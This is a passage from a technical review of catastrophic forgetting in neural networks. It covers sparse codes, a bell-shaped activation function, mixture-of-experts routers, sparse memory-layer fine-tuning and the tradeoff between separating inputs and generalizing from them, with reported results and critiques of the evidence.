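Even complete separation may not be enough if training can still change the old pathways. In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) gave each handwritten digit its own pathway through the hidden layers, with no connections between pathways. When they trained the network on 0 to 8 and then on 9, accuracy on the old digits fell to about 40%. When they froze the old pathways and rehearsed with noisy averages of the old images, accuracy on the old digits stayed between 80% and 90%, wherever they split the digits into old and new.

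The loss function is a likely cause. It rewards activity in the correct pathway and penalizes activity in all the others, so training on one digit changes every pathway even though they share no weights. Training on 9s, for example, trains the pathways for 0 to 8 to stay inactive. Because a 4 looks somewhat like a 9, the pathway for 4s may become less responsive to 4s too. Shen and colleagues found a similar problem, in which training weakened the connections to other classes.

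### Interference through silent units

When only the output weights are trained, the gradient overlap of two inputs is the dot product of their hidden representations. Lan and colleagues derived the extra term that appears when the hidden layer is also trained.

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output. For input A, hidden unit i receives the total zᵢ(A) = vᵢ · A + bᵢ, where vᵢ lists its incoming weights and bᵢ is its bias. The activation function σ turns this total into an activation, and the unit connects to the output with weight uᵢ:

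f(A) = Σᵢ uᵢ · σ(zᵢ(A))

The gradient of f(A) has three kinds of entry for each hidden unit. Here σ′ is the slope of the activation function, and Aⱼ is the j-th entry of the input.

- For the output weight uᵢ, the entry is σ(zᵢ(A)).
- For the bias bᵢ, it is uᵢ · σ′(zᵢ(A)).
- For the incoming weight from input j, it is uᵢ · σ′(zᵢ(A)) · Aⱼ.

In the gradient overlap with B, the output weights contribute the dot product of the activations. The biases contribute a sum of products of slopes, and the incoming weights contribute the same sum multiplied by A · B. The total is

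∇f(A) · ∇f(B) = Σᵢ σ(zᵢ(A)) · σ(zᵢ(B)) + (A · B + 1) · Σᵢ uᵢ² · σ′(zᵢ(A)) · σ′(zᵢ(B))

(The lemma that Lan and colleagues print has a slightly different second term, but the previous line of their proof agrees with this one.)

Sparse activity makes the first term small, but the second depends on slopes instead of activations. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with Tanh, an S-shaped activation function that is zero and steepest when its input is zero. Suppose a hidden unit receives 0 for input A and 1 for input B. Its activations are 0 and 0.76, so it adds nothing to the first term. Its slopes are 1 and 0.42, so if its output weight is 1 and the dot product of A and B is zero, it adds 0.42 to the second term. Training on B changes the unit's bias, which makes its activation for A nonzero and changes the network's output for A.

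This objection is weaker for networks whose silent units also have zero slope. ReLU, a very common activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope is zero for negative inputs. Units that lose a simple winner-take-all competition also pass no gradient. In these networks, a unit adds to the second term only if it is active for both inputs, so two codes with no active units in common have no gradient overlap. The two inputs can still interfere over many steps, because changes to the incoming weights can alter which units are active.

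### A bell-shaped activation function

Lan and colleagues wanted an activation function that is close to zero for most inputs and also flat there. They proposed

σ(z) = h / (1 + |z/c|ᵈ)

where h sets the height of the bell, c its width and d the steepness of its sides. (They call it the elephant function, because elephants supposedly never forget.) With h = 1, c = 1 and d = 4, the activation is 1 at z = 0, 0.5 at z = 1, 0.06 at z = 2 and 0.01 at z = 3. The slope is zero at the center and 1 in size at z = 1, then shrinks to 0.11 and 0.02. Each unit responds only when its total input is in a narrow band, and outside the band both terms of the overlap are small. In the limit of vertical sides, Lan and colleagues proved that the overlap is exactly zero if the two inputs give every hidden unit totals that differ by more than 2c.

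In a simple test, they trained networks on 200 points of a sine wave in order from left to right, showing each point only once. The final mean squared error was 0.008 with the bell-shaped function and between 0.45 and 0.47 with four standard functions, including ReLU and Tanh. Always answering zero would give 0.5, so the standard networks had retained almost nothing useful. A network trained to have sparse representations did only slightly better, at 0.41.

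Their main experiments were in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Forgetting can occur even within a single game, because the program encounters different situations as it improves. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the total reward that each possible move will bring. It trains on random samples from a buffer of past experience, which is a form of rehearsal. Rainbow is a more elaborate version of DQN. The table gives average scores on ten Atari games after 50 million frames, with a buffer of a million experiences.

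| Game | DQN, ReLU | DQN, bell-shaped | Rainbow, ReLU | Rainbow, bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 309 | 912 | 300 | 402 |
| Battlezone | 21,664 | 26,176 | 24,104 | 19,600 |
| Bowling | 44 | 44 | 27 | 24 |
| Double Dunk | −1.9 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Frostbite | 3,074 | 6,001 | 2,825 | 3,961 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 12,996 | 28,411 | 24,583 | 25,421 |
| Name This Game | 3,573 | 4,847 | 12,321 | 11,384 |
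| Phoenix | 4,346 | 11,110 | 6,442 | 26,033 |
| Q*bert | 11,081 | 15,454 | 14,477 | 16,160 |
| River Raid | 9,560 | 14,339 | 10,054 | 9,563 |

With DQN, the bell-shaped function scored higher than ReLU in eight games, tied in one and scored lower in one. With Rainbow, it scored higher in five and lower in five, although some of these differences are well within the noise. Local winner-take-all with blocks of four also scored higher than ReLU in seven of the ten games with DQN. All these runs used the new functions only in the last hidden layer and kept ReLU in the layers that process the image.

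A program can score better without forgetting less. The best evidence that the bell-shaped activation function reduces forgetting comes from four simpler tasks, in which Lan and colleagues reduced the buffer from 10,000 experiences to as few as 32. Performance stayed high with that function but dropped sharply with the others, as one would expect if it partly replaces rehearsal.

The benefit did not extend to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the program's choice of actions directly. In simulated robot tasks with one such method, the bell-shaped function did about as well as ReLU in most cases. The function's width also needs tuning. The best width was around 0.1 for Battlezone and 1.2 for Q*bert, and Lan and colleagues have no principled way to choose it.

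### Choosing which changes to penalize

Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a sparse code differently. The network's own activity stays dense, and the sparse code only determines which changes to penalize. After each task, their method goes through four steps:

1. Store up to 500 images from the tasks so far, and record the network's representation of each.
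2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these representations. This is a small network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a code with few active units.
3. For each stored image, find the small changes to the representation that would change the sparse code the most. Keep the few strongest directions and their strengths, and discard the autoencoder.
4. During later training, penalize the network when its representation of a stored image moves in those directions.

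If δ is the change in an image's representation since the end of the task, the penalty is proportional to

Σₖ sₖ² · (vₖ · δ)²

where vₖ is the k-th direction and sₖ is its strength. The representation can move in any other direction without penalty.

Faber and colleagues applied this to a large pretrained image network that learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. In the table, "replay" means rehearsal with the stored images, and "keeping every snapshot" means using the stored images and directions from all earlier tasks instead of only the latest set.

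| Method | Accuracy on all 100 classes |
|---|---|
| No protection | 9.8% |
| Penalty alone | 27.6% |
| Penalty, keeping every snapshot | 51.4% |
| Replay alone | 45.6% |
| Penalty and replay | 72.3% |
| Penalty and replay, keeping every snapshot | 76.0% |

Adding the penalty to replay raised accuracy by 27 points. But even the version without replay needs stored images, because the penalty applies to their representations. With the penalty but without replay or the older snapshots, the network still got nearly three quarters of the test images wrong.

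The sparse code accounts for only a small part of the benefit. Most of the improvement over replay alone seems to come from holding the old representations in place at all. Faber and colleagues compared the sparse code with other ways of choosing the directions, keeping replay, the snapshots, the number of directions and the total strength of the penalty the same. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 71.7% with random directions, 76.1% with the sparse autoencoder and 77.3% with directions from the classifier's own weights. On two other benchmarks, the sparse autoencoder beat random directions by 1.9 and 0.3 points.

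The comparison with replay also somewhat favors the full method, because keeping every snapshot takes more memory with each task. In a smaller network trained from scratch, the full method reached only 28.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 36.3% for the replay method DER++.

### The contribution of frozen features

Many of the best results for sparse networks depend on features from a frozen, pretrained network. Lan and colleagues tested their bell-shaped activation function against ReLU on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 hidden units trained directly on the pixels, the bell-shaped function reached 23.9% accuracy and ReLU reached 17.3%. With the frozen features that Bricken and colleagues had used, the figures were 75.5% and 69.7%. The frozen features therefore added more than 50 points, compared with about six from the change of activation function.

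The ReLU network's 69.7% is also far above the 21% that Bricken and colleagues reported for a standard network with the same features. They made 2,000 passes through each pair of classes to encourage forgetting, while Lan and colleagues made a single pass and tuned the learning rate. Training length can therefore matter much more than sparse activity.

*Episodic looking* reports a recent comparison of several methods on the same frozen features. The networks learned to sort new kinds of object, such as seals and whales, into broad categories from CIFAR-100. Bricken's network averaged 81.3% and the fly model 80.7%. A much simpler method with no sparse code got 80.8% by storing the average features of each category and choosing the closest. This fits Shen and colleagues' proof that the fly model's weights approach class averages. When the features are already good, averaging them may provide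 most of the protection against interference.

The same comparison included a network in which a fixed random projection chose 32 of 1,000 hidden units and ordinary training adjusted the weights. Its accuracy on a new kind of object later fell by up to 10.1 points on average, compared with 6.4 for a single dense layer.

These tests are also small and artificial. The photographs are 32 pixels wide, the tasks have sharp boundaries, and the only skill tested is image classification. Good performance in ordinary training also does not necessarily predict good performance when classes are learned in sequence. Lan and colleagues tried a type of image network that can reach about 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it learns all the classes together. When it learned them two at a time from scratch, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing.

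Similar images remain a problem even with good features. In *Episodic looking*, photographs of sharks and whales shared 82% of their active units on average, while two photographs from the same class shared 90%. When the paper's model had to separate fish from aquatic mammals, most of its forgetting came from confusing sharks with dolphins and whales. A code with more separation could reduce the overlap between sharks and whales, but it would also reduce the overlap between two photographs of sharks.

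## Mixture-of-experts models and memory layers

Many large language models separate inputs by using different blocks of weights for them, rather than different individual units. For each piece of text, a mixture-of-experts model activates a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A memory layer looks up a few rows in a large table of trainable vectors. Engineers use both mainly to let a model store more without more computation per input. Both also leave most of their weights idle at any moment, and a training step doesn't change weights that were idle.

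### How a router selects experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Most current models are transformers, whose layers process each vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, many feed-forward networks replace the single one, and a router selects among them:

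1. The router computes a score for each expert, usually the dot product of the token's vector with a learned vector for that expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

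Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₂(x). The other two experts don't affect the output, so they receive no gradient. Therefore, if two tokens share no experts, their gradients don't overlap within the experts.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose router picks 10 of 512 experts for each token. If it picked at random, two tokens would share only about 2% of their experts. But a single training step often covers thousands of tokens, and the overlaps add up, as they do with sparse codes. The experts can confine learning only if tokens in the new data mostly go to the same few experts and tokens in the old data mostly go to others.

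All tokens also share much of the model, including the attention layers, the router and, in many models, some of the experts. Training on any text can change these shared parts. Many researchers therefore freeze the original model and train small new experts alongside it. Each new expert is usually a LoRA module, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. Freezing protects the original weights, but later training can still cause forgetting in the new experts and their router.

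### When the router forgets

If training on a new task changes the router, the router may send old inputs to the wrong experts. The right expert could still retain everything it learned from the old task but no longer receive that task's inputs.

In *MoB*, Vyas (2025) tested this with four small networks as experts, which learned the handwritten digits two at a time. He compared a learned router with a fixed rule, which he describes as an auction. For each batch of images, the rule gives each expert a score, which is its current error on the batch plus a penalty that grows with the amount of earlier learning it has to protect. The expert with the lowest score trains on the batch.

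| Method | Final accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 19.8% | 99.8 points |
| Experts with a learned router | 19.5% | 99.3 points |
| One network with EWC | 28.0% | 85.8 points |
| Experts chosen at random | 46.2% | 11.9 points |
| Experts chosen by the fixed rule | 88.8% | 11.9 points |

With a learned router, four experts did no better than one unprotected network. Vyas concludes that the experts kept what they had learned but the router stopped sending them the right images. This is plausible, but he did not check whether the old experts could still recognize their digits when given images of them. Accuracy would also have been about the same if the router had sent every task to the same expert. The fixed rule's score is hard to interpret too, because the rule relies on each expert's error, which can't be computed without the correct label, and Vyas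 doesn't explain how the network picks an expert for a test image.

Work on larger models supports the idea that both the router and the experts can cause forgetting. *SAME* (2026), which trains models on a series of tasks that combine images and text, identifies changes in each as a separate source of forgetting. *PASs-MoE* (2026) sets each expert's contribution by how strongly its LoRA weights respond to the input, instead of relying on a separately trained router, and this improved final performance. Bricken's sparse network similarly used each hidden unit's incoming weights as that unit's address.

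### Many kinds of token on one route

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* that much of the forgetting originates in the router's input. Attention has several heads, each of which gathers different information from earlier tokens. The model joins their outputs into one vector, and the router has to choose experts based on that mixture.

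Chen and colleagues studied this in the language model Qwen3-0.6B, using posts in Chinese and statements from the US central bank. Simple classifiers given only the router's input could predict the type of text, the opinion it expressed, and the token's frequency and position. Different heads contributed most to different features. A router that picks one expert per token can't respond to each feature separately, so it sends tokens with many different combinations of features to the same expert.

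To measure this mixing, they define an effective composition number for each route:

N_eff = 1 / Σ p(c)²

Here p(c) is the fraction of the route's old-task tokens that have the feature combination c. If all the tokens have the same combination, N_eff is 1. If four combinations are equally common, it is 1 / (4 × 0.25²), or 4. If one combination makes up 70% of the tokens and three others make up 10% each, it is 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9. So N_eff is a count of the combinations in which rare ones have little weight.

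After training on new data, the loss on old tasks rose more for routes with a higher N_eff. Chen and colleagues also prove that any m combinations account for at most a fraction √(m/N_eff) of a route's old tokens. If N_eff is 16, for example, any four combinations cover at most half the tokens, so an update that doesn't damage those four can still damage the rest.

Their explanation of why mixing does harm is less convincing. They found that tokens with the same combination have similar gradients, while the average gradients of different combinations are nearly at right angles. They conclude that updates for different combinations tend to conflict. But by the first-order rule, gradients at right angles don't interfere. Harm requires opposing gradients, which individual tokens might have even if the averages don't. In the second part of their proof, they assume that an update is likely to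 harm the combinations it doesn't suit. The link between mixing and forgetting is therefore mostly a correlation across routes. They pooled routes from different layers, so other differences between layers may contribute to that correlation.

### A separate router for each slice

To fix this, they cut the router's input into slices, one for each head, and give each slice its own router and experts. With eight slices and a choice of four experts for each, a token can take 4⁸, or 65,536, routes through only 32 experts.

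They tested it on TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes summarizing city council meetings, completing Python code and solving arithmetic problems. They froze the original model, so attention could mix features but training could not overwrite it. The table gives the average final score and the backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks after the model learns later ones.

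| Model | Method | Average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | One LoRA module for all tasks | 29.5% | −19.0% |
| 0.6B | One router, 4 experts | 37.8% | −11.2% |
| 0.6B | One router, 26 experts | 43.1% | −9.3% |
| 0.6B | A router for each slice | 46.7% | −4.5% |
| 8B | One LoRA module for all tasks | 54.0% | −7.3% |
| 8B | One router, 4 experts | 55.1% | −5.5% |
| 8B | A router for each slice | 56.9% | −5.1% |

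In the 0.6B model, backward transfer improved from −11.2% to −4.5%. The first figure comes from a router with only four possible routes, which is a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested a single router that picks five of 26 experts, which allows 65,780 combinations, and gave both networks the same total number of weights. Backward transfer with this router was −9.3%, so about 2 points of the improvement came from having more experts and routes, and nearly 5 from routing the slices separately. Separate routing also helped when they changed the order of the tasks, improving backward transfer from −18.3% to −9.6% in one order.

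The 8B model improved only from −5.5% to −5.1%, which may be due to chance, since Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. Part of the reason for the small gain is that the larger model forgot less to begin with. O-LoRA, which has no router and keeps the updates for different tasks orthogonal, scored −5.4%. The average score also varied with the number of slices: 53.1% with 2, 52.6% with 4, 54.5% with 8 and 56.9% with 16. The last figure matches the 8B model's score in the table, so the others are probably for that model too. If so, dividing the input into eight slices or fewer did worse than using a single router. The method looks useful for small models, but there is little evidence yet that it helps large ones.

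### Theory of experts in continual learning

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified setting, when experts prevent forgetting. Each task is a linear regression problem whose data contain a signal that identifies the task. In every round, one of N tasks arrives at random, and the router sends it to one of M experts. That expert makes the smallest change to its weights that fits the new data exactly, and the other experts don't change. The router then trains too, and a little random noise in its choices leads it to try different experts.

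A single expert keeps forgetting, and it forgets more when the tasks are more different. With enough experts, each one eventually settles on a single task. If there are more tasks than experts, each settles on a group of similar tasks. In the first case, the experts stop changing after an exploration period of T₁ rounds, and average forgetting after any later round t is

F(t) = F(T₁) · (T₁ − 1) / (t − 1)

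If exploration takes 100 rounds, for example, average forgetting at round 1,000 is about a tenth of what it was at round 100, because no new forgetting occurs after that and the early forgetting is averaged over more rounds.

For this to work, the router has to stop learning. Training first separates the router's scores for experts that specialize in different tasks, but if it continues, the scores eventually draw together again. Li and colleagues express the gaps between scores as powers of σ, a small number that measures how much the tasks vary. If σ is 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the gap is first about ten times the size of the router's random noise and later about a tenth of it, at which point the noise determines which expert gets the task. In simulations with six tasks, forgetting fell to almost zero when they froze the router in time, and fluctuated widely when they did not.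 Adding more experts than needed only made exploration take longer.

The theory's main limitation is that it relies on the same tasks recurring. During exploration the router receives all of them repeatedly in random order, which is close to the mixed training that prevents forgetting in ordinary networks. In the language model experiments, each task usually appears only once. A frozen router also can't learn where to send a new kind of task. The theory therefore explains how experts can preserve a fixed set of skills better than it explains how new ones can be added.

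### Load balancing and continued pretraining

If a router sends more tokens to a few experts early in training, those experts improve fastest, and the router then sends them even more. Engineers prevent this with load balancing, which pushes the router to use all the experts about equally. One method adds a term to the loss that penalizes uneven use. Another adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score and raises the bias for experts that get too few tokens.

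Balancing can conflict with separation. If a model trains only on computer code for a time, using all experts equally means sending code to experts that previously handled other things. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) tested this on OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. The experiment continued the model's original training for 16,500 steps on code alone. Two methods that adjust biases balanced the experts far better than the penalty did. They also made the model forget more of its earlier training text, because they sent tokens to experts the router would not otherwise have chosen.

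OLMoE is small by current standards, and there is little published evidence on larger models. The change was also fairly mild, since the original training text already contained code. Even so, the result shows that using experts evenly is different from keeping old and new knowledge in separate experts, and that improving one can worsen the other.

Removing load balancing altogether can also make forgetting worse. In *CP-MoE*, Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026) trained a model with eight added experts on eight language tasks. Without a balancing penalty, forgetting rose from 0.6 to 2.1 points, and average performance fell from 50.8% to 46.0%.

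### Separate experts or shared ones

The most direct way to stop tasks from overwriting each other is to give each one its own router and experts, then freeze them. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) trained a model in several stages and found the highest accuracy and least forgetting when each stage had its own router and group of experts. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also uses a separate router for each task. Its performance on a series of 100 image-classification tasks dropped sharply when all tasks shared one expanding router, but that version also lacked the components that identify the relevant task.

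Separate experts add to the model's size with every task and can't improve when a related task arrives later, and something still has to select the right set for each input. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a fixed set of experts that all tasks share. Before each new task, they train a temporary expert on a small sample of the task's data. They use it to steer the router towards the existing experts that respond to the sample most similarly, and to estimate which weights matter for the task, so that later training can avoid changing them. Then they discard the temporary expert.

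They compared this with four methods that learn a separate LoRA module for each task and freeze the earlier ones. The table gives forgetting, as well as performance on seven tasks the model never trained on. Each cell gives results for two orderings of the training tasks.

| Method | Forgetting (points) | Performance on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InfLoRA | 1.8 / 0.6 | 27.4% / 30.8% |
| O-LoRA | 1.2 / 2.3 | 33.3% / 27.4% |
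| GainLoRA with InfLoRA | 0.6 / 0.5 | 27.8% / 30.9% |
| GainLoRA with O-LoRA | 1.7 / 0.6 | 33.8% / 33.6% |
| Shared experts (Liu and colleagues) | 1.3 / 1.2 | 35.8% / 35.9% |

The shared experts did best on unseen tasks in both orders, but GainLoRA with InfLoRA forgot about half as much. This tradeoff is expected, although all the differences in forgetting are small.

In the shared design, most of the protection came from limiting changes to important weights, as in EWC. Adding only this limit to ordinary routed experts reduced forgetting from 2.3 to 0.8 points. Steering the router raised average performance slightly but did not reduce forgetting further. Routing alone may therefore not protect much against forgetting when tasks share experts.

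*Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives each task a learned subset of the weights inside each expert, and the subsets for different tasks can overlap. This resembles context-dependent gating, except that training selects the subsets and the model infers the task by comparing the input with a stored vector for each task. Kang and colleagues report less forgetting than with other small add-on modules. But they don't freeze the weights that tasks share, so new tasks can still overwrite them.

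### A table with a million slots

A memory layer takes separation much further. It is a table of slots, each with a key that determines when the model reads the slot and a value that the model gets from it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that a memory layer resembles a mixture-of-experts layer with one tiny expert for every slot. They replaced one of the 22 feed-forward networks in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million slots.

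For each token, the layer computes a query vector, finds the 32 keys that match it best, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted sum of the 32 corresponding values, after some further processing. Four heads do this in parallel with different queries. To avoid comparing each query with a million keys, the layer builds each key from two halves, one from each of two lists of 1,000 half-keys.

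This is much like Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, except that training chooses the addresses. Lin and colleagues fix the addresses after the original training, however. When they teach the model something new, they freeze everything except the values in a few slots, which they choose separately for each batch of training text. They rank the slots by a score called TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the words that best characterize a document:

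score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] · ln[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads slot i, and the sum covers all slots. B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that read slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches.

Suppose one slot receives 1% of the model's reads on the new text, and the model also reads it in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1001/1001), which is zero. Another slot receives only 0.1% of the reads on the new text, but the model reads it in just nine background batches. Its score is 0.001 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.0046. The second slot ranks higher even though the model reads it a tenth as often on the new text. Training then changes only the values in the top-ranked slots, although the model still reads all the others.

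### Learning a thousand facts

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one fact at a time, with 64 paraphrases of the fact in each batch. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a different set of questions, to see what it had forgotten. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which changed only 500 memory slots per batch. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

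These drops are relative to a low starting point, since the ordinary model seems to have scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions before it learned the facts. But the difference between the methods is large, and it also appeared on other tests and when the model learned from Wikipedia passages instead of single facts. Lin and colleagues tried many settings for each method, and sparse memory fine-tuning consistently caused less forgetting for a given amount of learning.

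Sparse memory fine-tuning used plain gradient descent, while the other two methods used a version of Adam. This difference doesn't explain the result, because the sparse method still forgot less when all three used Adam. Plain gradient descent reduced the sparse method's forgetting further, which fits Bricken's finding that Adam works badly with sparse activity.

### Why updating every slot still causes forgetting

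Although a memory layer reads very few slots per token, Lin and colleagues found that updating all of those slots caused more forgetting than updating only some of them. The model learned about as well either way.

The first-order rule explains why. Because the keys and queries are frozen, the weights that an input puts on the slots act like a fixed hidden representation. If pᵢ(A) is the weight that input A puts on slot i, a step that corrects what the layer reads out for a new input B changes what it reads out for A in proportion to

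Σ pᵢ(A) · pᵢ(B), taken over the slots that training can change.

Suppose A and B each put half their weight on a slot used for almost all text, perhaps because it helps with grammar. A puts the other half on a slot of its own, and B puts it on a slot specific to the new fact. If training changes both of B's slots, half of any correction to B carries over to A. If training changes only the slot specific to the new fact, it has to change that slot twice as much, but nothing carries over to A.

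Real batches contain many such common slots. One batch of 64 paraphrases can involve up to about 500,000 lookups, many of them to the same slots. Storing a fact takes far fewer slots. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model read both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. For a question about the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, they found 169, and changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

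The background sample also affects forgetting. The model forgot more when Lin and colleagues ranked slots only by how often it read them on the new text, especially when they updated few slots. It also forgot more when they used the trivia questions as the background sample. The method protects slots that the model reads often on the background sample, so it might not protect knowledge that is missing from the sample or rare in it. It only needs to keep a count for each slot, not the old text.

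### Tests in 2026

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, with half a billion parameters. They added memory layers to an existing model, trained these briefly on general conversations, and then trained the model to answer medical exam questions. They also tried a second score, based on KL divergence, which compares how often the model reads each slot on the new text and on the background text, instead of counting the background batches in which it reads the slot.

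| Method | Medical exam | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| Sparse memory, KL divergence | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot very little, but it also learned less. With the original TF-IDF score, it learned almost nothing, although it gained 2.5 points when training could also adjust how strongly the memory layers affected the model. The comparison did not match the methods for how much they learned, so some of the sparse method's advantage over LoRA may come from learning less.

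Adding memory layers worked better than replacing feed-forward networks with them. Replacement raised perplexity by about 26%, even with sparse updates. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier version of the experiment that used replacement. In that version, whether TF-IDF or KL divergence preserved old knowledge better depended on which set of questions the model trained on.

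Wu's experiment is much larger in scale but isn't a replication. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in a built-in table with 320 million rows. The last two or three tokens determine which 16 rows the model reads, through a formula that training cannot change. Wu taught the model to inflect words in seven languages, including Northern Sami, Navajo and Amharic, one after another. One version of the training changed only the table, updating every row the model read for the new examples, without using a score to exclude common rows. The other two versions used LoRA modules throughout the main network, including all the experts.

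| What training changed | Change in representations of math problems | Change in representations of code | Average rise in loss on earlier languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table only | 26% | 15% | 0.31 |
| One LoRA module for all languages | 97% | 39% | 0.30 |
| A new LoRA module for each language, then merged into the model | 64% | 35% | 0.16 |

Updating only the table changed the model's general representations much less. But the model forgot earlier languages as much as with one shared LoRA module, and it learned the difficult languages less well. Wu concludes that new knowledge should go only into the table, because the effect of updating it on general representations did not grow as the model learned more languages. The case for this is weaker than the first two columns suggest, because a changed representation isn't necessarily a worse one. The loss on math problems fell slightly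 with all three methods. The loss on code rose by 0.08 with the shared LoRA module and 0.02 with the merged ones, and barely changed with the table. These results also come from a single training run.

Training on each language changed between about 51,000 and 150,000 rows, fewer than a tenth of which had also been changed for earlier languages. This overlap was still enough to cause as much forgetting as sharing one LoRA module across all the languages.

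A second experiment suggests how a few rows can matter so much. In *Delta N-gram*, Wu (2026) kept the original table fixed and trained a small network to write changes on top of it. In eight rows, the changes grew to 4 to 12 times the size of the original rows. These rows correspond to token pairs in the examples' format, so training on any example changed them. Removing the changes to those eight rows eliminated more than 98% of the disturbance to math problems at the layer where the model reads the table. A TF-IDF score would probably have excluded these rows, as long as the background sample contained text that uses them.

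## What separation costs in generalization

If two inputs share no active units, training on one doesn't change the answer to the other, even when a change would have helped. French and Lewandowsky disagreed about whether sparse codes generalize worse, which can mean several things. A learner with separated codes transfers less from one input to related ones. It can treat a noisy version of a familiar input as new. It may also need more units and more examples to learn the same rule.

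### Ten features and one rule

Suppose every input has ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible inputs. A simple code has one unit for each value of each feature, such as "has feathers" and "has no feathers". More separated codes have one unit for each combination of values of two features, of three, or of all ten. The table assumes that learning changes only the output weights. The last column gives the number of well-chosen examples that are enough to determine all 1,024 answers, for any rule the code can express.

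| Features combined in each unit | Units | Carry-over to an input that differs in one feature | Carry-over to an input that differs in five | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90% | 50% | 11 |
| 2 | 180 | 80% | 22% | 56 |
| 3 | 960 | 70% | 8% | 176 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 1,024 |

If the right answer depends only on feathers, 11 examples are enough to learn this with the 20-unit code. The code in the last row is a look-up table, so training has to include every input.

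In return, the three larger codes can learn rules that the 20-unit code can't, such as "one of these two features, but not both", because the 20-unit code adds up the evidence from each feature separately.

In all these codes, how much learning about one input affects another depends only on how similar the inputs are. If a robin and a penguin each differ from a sparrow in one feature, combining three features per unit reduces the effect of learning about the sparrow on both of them from 90% to 70%. Because the code doesn't take the correct answers into account, it can't slightly reduce interference with the penguin without also slightly reducing useful generalization to the robin.

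### Noise

A circuit that separates similar inputs also tends to separate two views of the same thing. Suppose each unit adds up its inputs through random connections and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A noisy copy of an input might produce totals that correlate at 0.8 with the original's. The same object in an unrelated context would produce a correlation of 0.5, if object and context contribute equally. The table shows how many of the original's active units would fire again if the totals follow a bell curve.

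| Fraction of units active | Noisy copy | Same object, new context | Unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 1% | 38% | 13% | 1% |

The sparsest code separates the two contexts best, but it also loses most of its active units when the input is merely noisy. With a high threshold, most units that fire are only just above it, so a small change can silence them.

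Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) analyzed this tradeoff in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*. Their model neurons mix two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, through random connections. A readout must give different answers to different combinations and the same answer to noisy versions of one combination. Sparser activity makes different combinations easier to distinguish but makes it harder to give noisy versions the same answer. The best fraction of active neurons depends on the task, but it was close to 10% in every realistic case they analyzed. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs, such as controlling a smooth movement, favor denser codes than tasks that require telling random stimuli apart.

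Ten percent is far denser than the 0.4% that McClelland and Goddard used for the dentate gyrus. Very sparse codes can still work well, but random connections are probably not enough.

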